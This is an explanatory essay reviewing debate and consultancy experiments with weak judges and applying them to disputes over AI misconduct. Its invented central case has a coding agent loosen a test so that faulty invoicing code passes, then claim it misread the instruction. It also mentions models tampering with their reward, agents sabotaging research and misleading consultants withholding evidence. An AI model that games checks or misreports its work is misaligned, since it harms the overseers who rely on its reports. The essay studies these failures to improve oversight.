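# What debate experiments with non-expert judges imply for judging claims of AI misconduct

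## Debate, consultancy and the disputed accusation

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure for getting reliable answers from AI systems that know more than the person questioning them. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who could not settle the question alone reads the argument and picks a winner. Since 2023 several groups have tested whether judges do better with debate than with a single informed adviser, and in the main experiments they did. Most of those experiments used questions about short stories. Debate is harder to use when one AI system reports that another has done something dangerous or forbidden, the other denies it, and somebody has to decide which to believe. Whether debate would also help judges in these disputes depends largely on what each party knows and what the judge can check.

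### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. People can train a system with feedback by rewarding the outputs they prefer, but this works only while they can tell good outputs from bad ones, and they may be unable to do so with a very long proof. A second system could point out flaws in the first one's work, but those criticisms might themselves be mistaken, and someone would then have to point that out, and so on. In a debate, this exchange continues until it reaches something the judge can assess.

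In a debate, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum and the verdict is the training signal, so over many debates the systems learn to do whatever wins.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates this with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the opening answers would have chosen Bali without thinking about passports. The exchange follows a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments instead of listing every consideration for and against each place. If both sides choose their replies well, that line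 is evidence about the whole tree.

In the mathematical version of the argument, the human is replaced by a fast algorithm H, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of its input. If one system supplies a supporting argument x for a question q, H can answer questions of the form "is there an x such that H(q, x) accepts?", which make up the class NP. If an opponent then picks a reply y, the form becomes "is there an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question and both systems play optimally, H can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

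Counting primes shows how debate can reduce the judge's work to some addition and subtraction and one small test. Alice claims to know how many primes lie below some huge number, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice must then give the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half is false too, and Bob says which. They keep halving the disputed half until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime.

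Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies. With human judges, debate depends on what they call the central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, the best strategy for both systems should be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They regard the claim as an empirical matter, to be tested in each setting. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, also from 2018, asked whether the claim holds outside domains where statements are easy to fact-check, which is a serious question for accusations.

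The proposal also requires the debaters to be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute. The suggested remedy is to run the same model on both sides. The evidence that debaters reveal to the judge must also be impossible to fake. In the proposal's example, two parties cannot usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever uncovers the coin.

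### How the experiments define their terms

In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. In most of the experimental work, "debate" instead means that two debaters are given opposite answers to defend, exactly one of which is correct, as in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023).

The experiments compared debate with a setup called consultancy, in which the judge hears from one informed party, the consultant, who argues for an assigned answer and takes questions. The assigned answer is right half the time, and the judge does not know when. This imitates a bad case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which the people scoring a model's answers cannot tell true from false and so train the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

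Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge picks the correct answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured it for consultancy by running each question twice, with the consultant defending the right answer once and the wrong answer once, and averaging the results. If, for example, a judge sides with the consultant in 90% of cases when the consultant is right and 40% when the consultant is wrong, the judge is correct in 90% and 60% of those cases, so accuracy is 75%. A judge who believes every consultant scores 50%, the same as one who tosses a coin. For this reason, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for debate.

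A more demanding comparison is the unaided baseline, the accuracy of a judge who sees only the question and the two answers. Some experiments also set a ceiling by letting a judge read the source material directly.

Kenton and colleagues also studied versions in which one party picks its own side. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would have given. In open debate, one debater does the same, and its opponent has to argue for the other answer.

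### A story that the judge cannot read

A direct test of debate would require debaters far more capable than the judge and questions whose answers the experimenters know. Irving and colleagues suggested instead giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, which in their words replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". Their small demonstration used images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw each whole image, while the judge saw only the few pixels they revealed.

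Debates in ordinary language usually take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and are mostly science fiction from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. Hired writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four possible answers. Five other people then tried each question with only 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and at least three more answered it with no time limit. A question stayed in the dataset only if a majority agreed on one answer and a majority found the question clear and answerable. About half of the questions (3,360) form a "hard" subset, which most readers with the 40-second limit got wrong.

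*L-Eval* (2023), a later collection of tests for language models, reprints a typical question, which asks why a character called Syme accepted a mission with Tate. The correct answer is that he expected to collect a reward. The other options are that he needed a way back to Earth, that he respected Tate, and that he had no plan for his life. Anyone who has read the story can work out the answer, but other people have to guess, since general knowledge doesn't help with the motives of an invented character.

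In the hidden-passage task, experimenters take hard questions about science fiction stories and keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. They give the story to the debaters but not to the judge. The debaters may show the judge short extracts, and software confirms that each is word for word in the text. Michael and colleagues limited each turn to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations. Khan and colleagues marked every quotation as verified or unverified and told judges to trust only the verified ones. They warn that without these safeguards, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

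Kenton and colleagues object that withholding a text limits the judge artificially. Future AI systems will probably exceed people in reasoning and skill as well as in access to documents, and debates might go differently when the judge is behind in all three. The objection is fair if the aim is to imitate superhuman intelligence. It is weaker for accusations of misconduct, where the judge's problem is often not knowing what happened.

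### The weakened test

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision. A developer tells it to fix a rounding error in the invoicing software and to update the tests where needed. One test, a small program that checks the invoicing code, fails if any invoice total is off by more than a cent. The agent rewrites the invoicing code and changes the test to allow errors of up to a dollar. The test now passes, although the totals are still wrong.

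A second AI system, a watchdog that reviews the agent's work, reports that the agent deliberately weakened the test so that its faulty code would pass. The agent replies that it misread the instruction to "update the tests" as covering the one-cent limit. A manager who does not read code has to decide which account to believe. The watchdog is the accuser and the agent is the accused. The report is a misconduct claim, meaning an accusation that an AI system did something dangerous or forbidden, and this one also includes a claim about intent.

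The case is invented, but it resembles real ones. Kenton and colleagues cite research in which language models went from exploiting a faulty training signal in simple ways, such as flattery, to altering the mechanism that delivered their reward.

The watchdog has made two claims. The first is that the agent changed the test's limit from a cent to a dollar. If the company keeps proper logs, they will show which line changed and when, and the agent may not contest this. The second claim is about intent, which depends on whether the agent knew its code was still faulty when it edited the test, and whether it thought the instruction allowed the edit. Logs can help here too. If the agent ran the old test, saw it fail by forty cents and then changed only the limit, an innocent misreading looks less likely. But an agent that sincerely thought it was supposed to relax the limit could have left the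 same logs.

Asking the agent to explain itself may not help much. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a language model's explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its output. Their method for checking a model's claims, in which a human carries out small tests, covers only statements that are definitely true or definitely false. When the agent is a language model, "the agent meant to deceive" may not always be such a statement. Syme's motive is also a matter of intent, but the question about it has a correct answer because an author put the evidence in the text and independent readers agreed on what it showed. There may be no comparable evidence of the coding agent's intent.

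### Fitting the protocols to the dispute

If the manager questions only the agent, the arrangement is a consultancy. Zhang and colleagues also describe deciding whether to accept a single model's answer as a consultancy. If the manager instead reads only the watchdog's report and questions the watchdog, the watchdog is the consultant. If both argue and answer each other, the arrangement is a debate over whether the agent weakened the test on purpose. The unaided baseline would be the manager's accuracy when given only the charge and the denial, without arguments from either side.

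The experiments differ from a real accusation in some ways. Experimenters assign the sides, but an accused system has a reason to deny the charge whether or not it is true, so the manager learns very little from the denial alone. Open consultancy and open debate are closer to the real case because a party picks its own side. However, that party picks the answer it believes is correct, while an accused system might pick the one that clears it. The experiments are also designed so that half the consultants argue for the right answer, but the share of a watchdog's reports that are true need not be half.

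Another difference is that the 2018 argument concerns systems that have learned in training, over many judged debates, that lying loses. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has applied this idea to misconduct by sketching how debate training might keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its employer's work, for example by producing false results. The manager comes in later and has to settle a single dispute between two systems that may never have had such training.

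The most important difference is what the two sides know. In the hidden-passage experiments, both debaters read the same story, so if one quotes a sentence misleadingly, the other can expose this by showing the judge the next sentence. The coding agent may hold private information, meaning facts that neither the watchdog nor the judge can check. For example, there may be no record of a file it consulted or of its intermediate reasoning. The watchdog can then suspect a lie but have nothing to quote against it.

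Michael and colleagues suggest that using the same model on both sides may solve differences in skill or access to information. This can work in the reading task, because each copy receives the story. A second copy of the coding agent would match the first in skill, but it would have no information about the disputed job unless someone gave it the records. Irving and colleagues considered letting each debater inspect the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it works. They expected this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute". A watchdog with access only to files and logs could not inspect activations.

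In the reading experiments by Khan and colleagues, the debaters worked out their arguments in a scratchpad that the other participants could not see. Those private thoughts were about how to win, however, and the answer was in the story, which both sides could read. In the dispute over the weakened test, the accuser and the accused disagree about the agent's unseen reasoning itself. This can hurt an honest agent as much as it protects a dishonest one, because an agent that really did misread the instruction may have no verified quotation to prove it.

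## Experiments with human judges who cannot read the passage

In the first two experiments with debate on *QuALITY* questions, both from 2022, judges could look at the story for a short time, and debate did not help them. Later researchers hid the story completely in two experiments, one with human debaters and one with language models. In both, judges did about ten percentage points better with debate than with consultancy.

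### The null results of 2022

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read whole stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short extracts from the story. The writers did not know which answer was correct. Each time a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was right or 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

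The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They had 90 seconds per question and saw, depending on the round, the full story alone, the story with the writers' extracts, or the story with the extracts and both arguments. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and was also the one careful readers found most tempting. On these questions, the extracts raised judges' accuracy slightly, from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3%, but adding the arguments brought no further improvement (71.7%).

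In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, those who said they had read the extracts were more accurate than those who had not. Those who said they had read the arguments were no more accurate than those who had not. Twenty-one of the 91 had chosen to ignore the arguments, some from the start and some after finding them too misleading. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was part of the problem. Each writer had worked alone, so neither argument pointed out the other's flaws.

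*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals, in which new writers attacked the existing arguments. This time there were 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group of 32. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. They were right in 72.2% of cases and wrong in 20.7% after reading arguments and rebuttals, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% when they saw only the extracts. The researchers then changed the incentives so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges were then wrong about 13% of the time, with or without arguments. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

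Two raters gave a sample of the arguments more than 7 out of 10 on average, so bad writing does not seem to be the reason debate did not help. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate was not helpful for questions of this kind, but left open that it might work for others, such as highly technical ones.

A year later, Michael and colleagues got a positive result with the same dataset and offered three explanations for the difference. First, the 2022 debaters never had to defend themselves beyond a single rebuttal, so a false claim carried little risk. Second, the judges could not ask questions. Third, a judge who can skim the story for 90 seconds may learn more from it than from the arguments, and so pay little attention to them.

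### Debates between students

Michael and colleagues ran their experiment at New York University from February to August 2023. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges: twelve undergraduates on the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. They judged all 413 sessions. Two people debated in 154 of these, and a person acted as consultant in 96. The language model GPT-4 argued both sides in 87 debates and was the consultant in the remaining 76 sessions.

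At the start of a session, the judge read the question and the two answers and gave a probability for each. In a debate, both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge could then comment or ask questions, and the debaters replied in turn, until the judge chose to stop. A consultant could write 1,500 characters per turn, with up to 500 of verified quotation. These limits were twice a debater's, so that the judge could receive the same amount of material per round in either setting.

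The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability that the judge finally assigned to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who assigns 90% to the correct answer scores −0.15, one who stays at 50% scores −1, and one who assigns 90% to the wrong answer scores −3.32. Judges get the best average score under a rule like this by reporting what they really believe. The deduction of 0.05 per round discourages long debates, because debaters who went on indefinitely could reveal the entire story and leave nothing to test. It is small enough that a judge who is 90% sure can expect to gain from another round that would raise this to 92%. The scores counted only towards a leaderboard and did not affect the judges' hourly pay.

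Judges were right 84% of the time in human debate and 74% of the time in human consultancy. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 4% of such experiments (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4, and exposed less of the story, 3.5% compared with 5.8%. Some of the official answers were open to dispute, and Michael and colleagues estimated that even a judge who knew the full story would have been right only about 92.5% of the time.

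When GPT-4 argued, judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much per round as the human participants, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was material it had already used. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The 80% accuracy with GPT-4 consultants is therefore weak evidence for relying on a single adviser, because it depended on the adviser being bad at deception.

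Human consultancy looks even worse on the scoring rule, with an average score of −1.24, compared with −0.89 for human debate. Judges would have scored better, at −1, by declaring 50/50 at the outset and stopping there. They were right about three quarters of the time, but the rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and they also lost points for the extra rounds.

Michael and colleagues publish two transcripts chosen as illustrations, a debate and a consultancy on the same question. The judge has to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sells ammunition to two Cuban agents in Stockholm. The correct answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong answer is that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans.

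The debater with the wrong answer had a strong quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the opening statements, the judge gave that answer a 70% probability. The other debater eventually quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car, and a later one in which an official reports finding it. The judge ended up 99% confident in the correct answer, noting that this evidence came later in the story and that the opponent had not contested any of it.

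In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer with the same quotation. Over eleven rounds, the judge asked for the surrounding text, the first and last 500 characters of the story, whatever a dishonest debater might use to support the other answer, and Pashkov's own thoughts. The consultant admitted that somebody had arrested the Cubans but never showed the passage about the planted invoice. The judge finally gave the wrong answer a 60% probability and remarked that evidence might be hidden.

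### Why the judges went wrong

This consultancy is typical of the errors in that setting. Michael and colleagues read every session between humans that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded one or more causes for each. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not extract the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Participants noted in feedback sessions that such a consultant, when asked for evidence on the other side, could reply that the story contained none. A judge who has not read the story cannot tell whether that reply is honest.

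Debates failed most often because the honest debater, the one with the correct answer, made a mistake. In 46% of the failed debates, that debater didn't present important evidence when it was needed. Judges also contributed by stopping a quarter of the failed debates after a single round. They stopped another 8% immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could answer their latest reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both situations. There were only about 25 wrong verdicts in each setting, so a single case changes any of these percentages by about four points.

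Judges' stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely after debates than after consultancies. The average gap was 11 percentage points in human debate and 17 in human consultancy. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in both. When judges in human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time.

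The comparison between debate and consultancy was imperfect. The researchers devised the consultancy baseline only in June 2023, after months of debates, and some participants had joined or left by then. Those who remained had plenty of practice at debate but were still learning how to question a consultant, which may have made consultancy look worse than it is. The significance test also treats every session as independent, although many sessions shared a story and some shared a question.

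Michael and colleagues checked some of this and found that the story or question used in a session did little to predict whether the judge would be right. Debate still had the advantage in a statistical model that allowed for differences between judges, but the p-value was 0.0487, only just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. On its own, the experiment is decent but fragile evidence that debate beats consultancy.

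### Model debaters and trained judges

Khan and colleagues strengthened the evidence with a larger comparison that used language models in place of the student debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments for each turn, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive one. Every session lasted three rounds. Transcripts could contain at most 900 words, so no method could win by giving judges more to read.

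The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21 based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their written explanations, without using the correct answers. In the main test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, with no feedback on whether they were right.

Accuracy was 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy, the same ten-point gap that Michael and colleagues found. In earlier trial runs, Khan and colleagues varied the instructions, the models and the length of the arguments. Accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy in every run that included both, and accuracy with debate was between 86% and 92% in all of the GPT-4 runs.

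Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. This baseline came from a separate run with 24 different questions, so the apparent 28-point gain from debate is approximate. The choice of questions probably doesn't explain much of the gain, because accuracy with debate had varied little from one set to another. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a more direct check, measuring accuracy before the debate begins.

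Khan and colleagues also tested whether letting the judge ask questions helps. Some judges commented after each round of the debate, while others read a finished transcript. Both groups were right 88% of the time. This surprised the researchers, because a judge who can intervene can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Michael and colleagues had found in pilot sessions that debates without a judge's questions were more confusing for everyone. The findings may differ because the pilots had no fixed length and ran until both debaters agreed to stop, or because a competent opponent already raises most of what a judge would ask.

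This result also helps explain why debate helped so little in 2022. The judges who read finished transcripts did very well, even though they could not ask questions and their debates stopped after three rounds, so neither questions from the judge nor an open-ended debate can be essential. Of the three explanations that Michael and colleagues gave, that leaves the judges' access to the story. In 2022, people who could skim the text and see a few well-chosen extracts were right almost three quarters of the time without the arguments, which then had little to add. The experiments differ in other ways, such as who was arguing, so the comparison is not decisive, but it suggests that debate is most useful when the judge has no other way to see the evidence.

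Judges in the main test stated their confidence on a scale from 5% to 95%, so uncertain verdicts can be set aside. Among judges who read finished debates, dropping every verdict given with less than 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. This is useful if a wrong verdict would be harmful and someone else can handle the remaining cases. About 77% of the discarded verdicts must also have been right, since overall accuracy was 88%. Debate beat consultancy at every confidence threshold, and the debate judges in this test tended to be underconfident. Pooling several judges' verdicts on a question, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy with debate to between 95% and 98%.

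Khan and colleagues then read all 161 cases in which a judge had been wrong and sorted the causes much as Michael and colleagues had. The table shows the share of wrong verdicts that each cause contributed to. A dash means the cause did not apply or was not a category in that experiment.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Michael and colleagues: consultancy | Michael and colleagues: debate | Khan and colleagues: consultancy | Khan and colleagues: debate |
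|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get the key evidence from the consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Honest side used the evidence badly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge missed something clear | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Honest side did not answer its opponent | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotations | – | – | 5% | 26% |
| Correct answer was only implicit in the story | 8% | 4% | 4% | 14% |

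In both experiments, consultancy fails mostly because the judge never sees the evidence that matters, while debate fails mostly because the honest debater does not use that evidence despite having access to it. Often this happened because GPT-4-Turbo repeated an old quotation when it could have found a better one. Both research groups find this encouraging, since more skilled debaters should make fewer such mistakes. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that more skilled debaters will also be better at defending wrong answers, and later work on persuasiveness examines which effect is larger.

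All of this evidence comes from questions about short stories. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the New York University experimenters, lists this as a caveat to the positive results. For accusations of misconduct, though, the subject matter is probably less of a problem than how the researchers selected the questions.

### The decisive passage

In both experiments the debaters had read the whole story, and the researchers kept only questions that had a settled answer. Michael and colleagues dropped any question that even one unhurried reader had answered wrongly. Khan and colleagues also required all of those readers to call the question answerable and unambiguous. So nearly every question could be settled by evidence in the text, and the honest debater could find that evidence. When honest debaters lost, they could usually have won with a better quotation.

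Part of the dispute over the weakened test has the same structure as these experiments. If both systems can read the company's logs, the watchdog can show the manager the line that the coding agent changed. A manager who questioned only the agent might never learn that the line exists. The experiments give the manager fairly good reason to hear both sides on this point.

In the debate about Pashkov's motive, either side could quote the scene with the planted invoice, but if the company has no record of the agent's reasoning, neither the watchdog nor the agent has a passage like that about the agent's intent. A more skilled watchdog would not help then, because there would be no better quotation to find. The closest parallel in the experiments is the questions whose answers were hard to show with quotations, which played a part in a quarter of the wrong verdicts that Khan and colleagues recorded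 for debate.

The manager may also draw the wrong conclusion when the watchdog doesn't answer a claim. Michael and colleagues noticed that debaters quoted less of the story than consultants did, and they suggest that this is because a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it. That was a sensible way to judge in their experiment, because the opponent had read the same pages and had every reason to quote them. But if the agent says that it misread the instruction and the watchdog has no answer, the watchdog may just be unable to see what the agent was thinking. A manager who counted an uncontested claim as a strong one, as the judge of the Pashkov debate did, could clear an agent that had weakened the test on purpose.

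Ideally the manager would recognise such a case and decline to decide. The judges in these experiments were good at knowing when to be unsure, but a debater could almost always quote the evidence they needed. Neither experiment tested whether people's confidence falls as it should when neither side can produce the evidence that would settle the question.

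## Experiments with weaker models as judges

Language models are far cheaper judges than people, so researchers can use them to test many more variations of a debate. Khan and colleagues collected a total of 6,476 verdicts from people, while the experiments by Kenton and colleagues used about five million model responses. Two of the variations matter a good deal for accusations of misconduct: debates without verified quotations, and debates in which the judge can see everything the debaters see.

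### GPT-4-Turbo as the judge

In their main test with a model judge, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo both to argue and to judge, so the judge was weaker than the debaters only because it could not read the story. Given just the question and the two answers, it was right 48% of the time, which is close to chance. Its accuracy was 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate. When it could read the story, its accuracy was 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it.

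Human judges were more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo in every setting. The difference was largest with consultancy, where people were right 78% of the time and the model benefited very little from the consultant. Taking the majority of three verdicts from the model raised its accuracy with debate by about four percentage points, but did not help with consultancy. This fits what the researchers found when they read the human judges' mistakes, because judging again can correct a careless reading but can't supply evidence that a consultant has withheld.

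Weaker judges gained less from debate. According to Valentine, one of the experimenters, debate helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and had no clear effect for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also became much less accurate when a debate went beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held steady. Debate is supposed to let weak judges supervise strong systems, but some judges may be too weak to benefit from it.

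### Biases in model judges

Khan and colleagues found four biases in their model judges. The judges preferred longer arguments, even when those arguments were worse. They favoured answers in certain positions, so swapping the two answers could reverse the verdict. They were overconfident, whereas people who judged the same debates tended to be underconfident. They also sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

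Experimenters can control for some of a judge model's biases. Khan and colleagues imposed strict word limits and had the model judge each debate twice, with the answers in both orders. Overconfidence is harder to control. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% sure of a verdict that it reversed when the answers switched places.

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) reports a similar problem in five smaller models. One copy of a model gave a true answer to a question from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, another vigorously defended a false answer, and a third judged. Even the smaller models could argue a judge out of the true answer, often leaving it highly confident in the false one. If a company let a model decide between the watchdog and the coding agent, the model's confidence would be weak evidence that its verdict was right.

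The problem with unverified quotations was easier to fix. Khan and colleagues took finished debates on 150 questions and changed only the marks on one side's quotations, from "verified" to "unverified". At first this made no difference to the judge's accuracy, so the judge was evidently ignoring the marks. After the researchers rewrote its instructions to explain the marks more clearly, accuracy was high when they marked the incorrect side's quotations as unverified and low when they marked the correct side's that way.

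The quotations were the same in every version, so the judge that improved was relying on the marks. That is sensible if the marks are accurate, but it gives whoever controls the verification great influence over the verdict.

### Debates without quotations

Khan and colleagues ran the hidden-passage task in three forms to find out how much the quotations mattered. Debaters could both argue and quote in the usual form, only argue in the second, and only quote in the third. GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge throughout, and the researchers made the same comparison for consultancy.

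In both debate and consultancy, judges were least accurate when they saw only arguments and most accurate when they saw only quotations. A party defending the wrong answer could lie more easily without quotations. When judges saw only quotations, the advantage shifted strongly to the party with the right answer, because the other could no longer surround its quotations with persuasive commentary. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find debates that include them more natural to read.

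So the arguments, on balance, made the judge less accurate. There was some sign of this in the 2022 experiments, where the extracts helped judges slightly and the arguments added nothing. The human judges in the later experiment also seem to have relied more on the evidence than on the rhetoric. Of the 16 who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they based their decisions mostly on quotations.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that verified quotations contribute more to accuracy on this task than argument does. They also point out that neither research group found that a strong model judge did better after three rounds than after one. In the first round, both debaters write at the same time, so neither can answer the other. The 2018 proposal depends on each side exposing the other's lies, but these judges seem to have done just as well without any rebuttals.

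The contest itself can still help the judge, because even debaters who can only quote have a reason to find passages their opponents would rather leave out. A consultant defending the wrong answer faces no opponent who would look for such passages. The experiments therefore support having two opposed parties search the same reliable record, but give weaker support for letting them argue about it afterwards.

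This also partly supports the warning by Khan and colleagues about debaters who invent their own story. They expect useful forms of debate to rely on evidence that someone can check, such as trusted publications, simulations or experimental data. They add that stronger models may know things from their training that no tool can easily verify.

### Nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether the findings hold beyond short stories. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as debater and consultant. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and the weakest, Gemma7B.

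In three of the tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see: *QuALITY* stories, Wikipedia articles, or experts' explanations of the answers to very difficult science questions. Five others had no hidden text: general academic knowledge, school mathematics, formal logic, TruthfulQA, and the same science questions without the explanations. In the ninth task, everyone could see an image that went with the question. In these six tasks without hidden texts, the debaters' only possible advantage over the judge was greater ability.

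Debate beat consultancy across all nine tasks, but it compared less favourably with judges answering alone. The table shows whether each judge was more accurate after a debate than alone. It omits the image task, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge and where the difference was not significant.

| Judge | Tasks with a hidden text | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma7B | No better | Worse |
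| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges on tasks where the judge has the same information as the debaters. Gemma7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debaters no more capable than itself. If Kenton and colleagues are right, debate gives a small benefit or none on such tasks.

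Khan and colleagues had already seen similarly disappointing results in their preliminary work. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it did worse than a single model answering alone on nine of ten standard tests, all except TruthfulQA. GPT-4 debaters also didn't improve Claude 2's answers to general academic questions. A debate may distract a judge who can already work out the answer.

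On the tasks with a hidden text, Kenton and colleagues also let each judge read the text and answer alone. Every judge did better this way than with debate or consultancy. Even Gemma7B, a weak model, used the information better when it read the text itself than when debaters selected from it. When the judge can be given the source, doing so is probably the first step.

The researchers also read 24 debates without hidden texts in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had chosen the wrong answer. Half were about logic problems, and in 11 of those 12 the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. This is a serious problem for the idea that a lie is easier to refute than to tell, because a refutation doesn't help if the judge cannot recognise it.

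Model judges might improve with practice, because companies seldom train models to judge debates. Khan and colleagues raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six points by showing it a few debates with the correct verdicts, but Kenton and colleagues tried six examples and found no significant improvement.

### When the model chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues reused existing sessions to study open consultancy and open debate, in which one party picks its own side. They checked which answer Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked the question directly, then selected the consultancies in which it had argued for that answer. For open debate, they treated the debater arguing for that answer as the one that had chosen its side.

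In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so they were very accurate when it was right and very inaccurate when it was wrong. In open debate, the opponent sometimes talked judges out of a right answer, but more often talked them out of a wrong one. Judges were therefore somewhat less accurate than in consultancy when the first debater had chosen correctly, but much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly.

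Whether open consultancy or open debate gives more accurate judgments overall depends on how often the model chooses correctly. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges in open consultancy are right in 95% of cases when the model is right and 20% when it is wrong, while judges in open debate are right in 85% and 60%. If the model is right 90% of the time, consultancy gives 87.5% accuracy and debate 82.5%. If the model is right only half the time, consultancy gives 57.5% and debate 72.5%. The two methods are equally accurate when the model is right 80% of the time.

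In the experiment, open consultancy was more accurate than open debate on tasks with a hidden text and about equally accurate on the others. This supports trusting a single adviser only if the adviser is usually right.

Gemini Pro 1.5 was defending the answer it would have given anyway, so its wrong answers were honest mistakes. As *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* points out, a liar must also believe the claim is false. A coding agent that knew it had weakened the test might deny it, and its denials would be wrong more often than its sincere answers. The more often agents lie like this, the stronger the case for hearing an opponent, provided the opponent has access to the evidence.

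The models in these experiments had also been trained to be honest, and Khan and colleagues found that they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Concessions make a judge look more accurate than it is, so the researchers tried to reduce them by choosing tempting wrong answers and adjusting the instructions. They consider it unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. A system trying to escape blame is unlikely to concede so readily.

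### Is consultancy too weak a baseline?

Debate's most consistent success in these experiments is that it beats consultancy, but critics doubt that this is much of an achievement. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing a single side that is wrong half the time.

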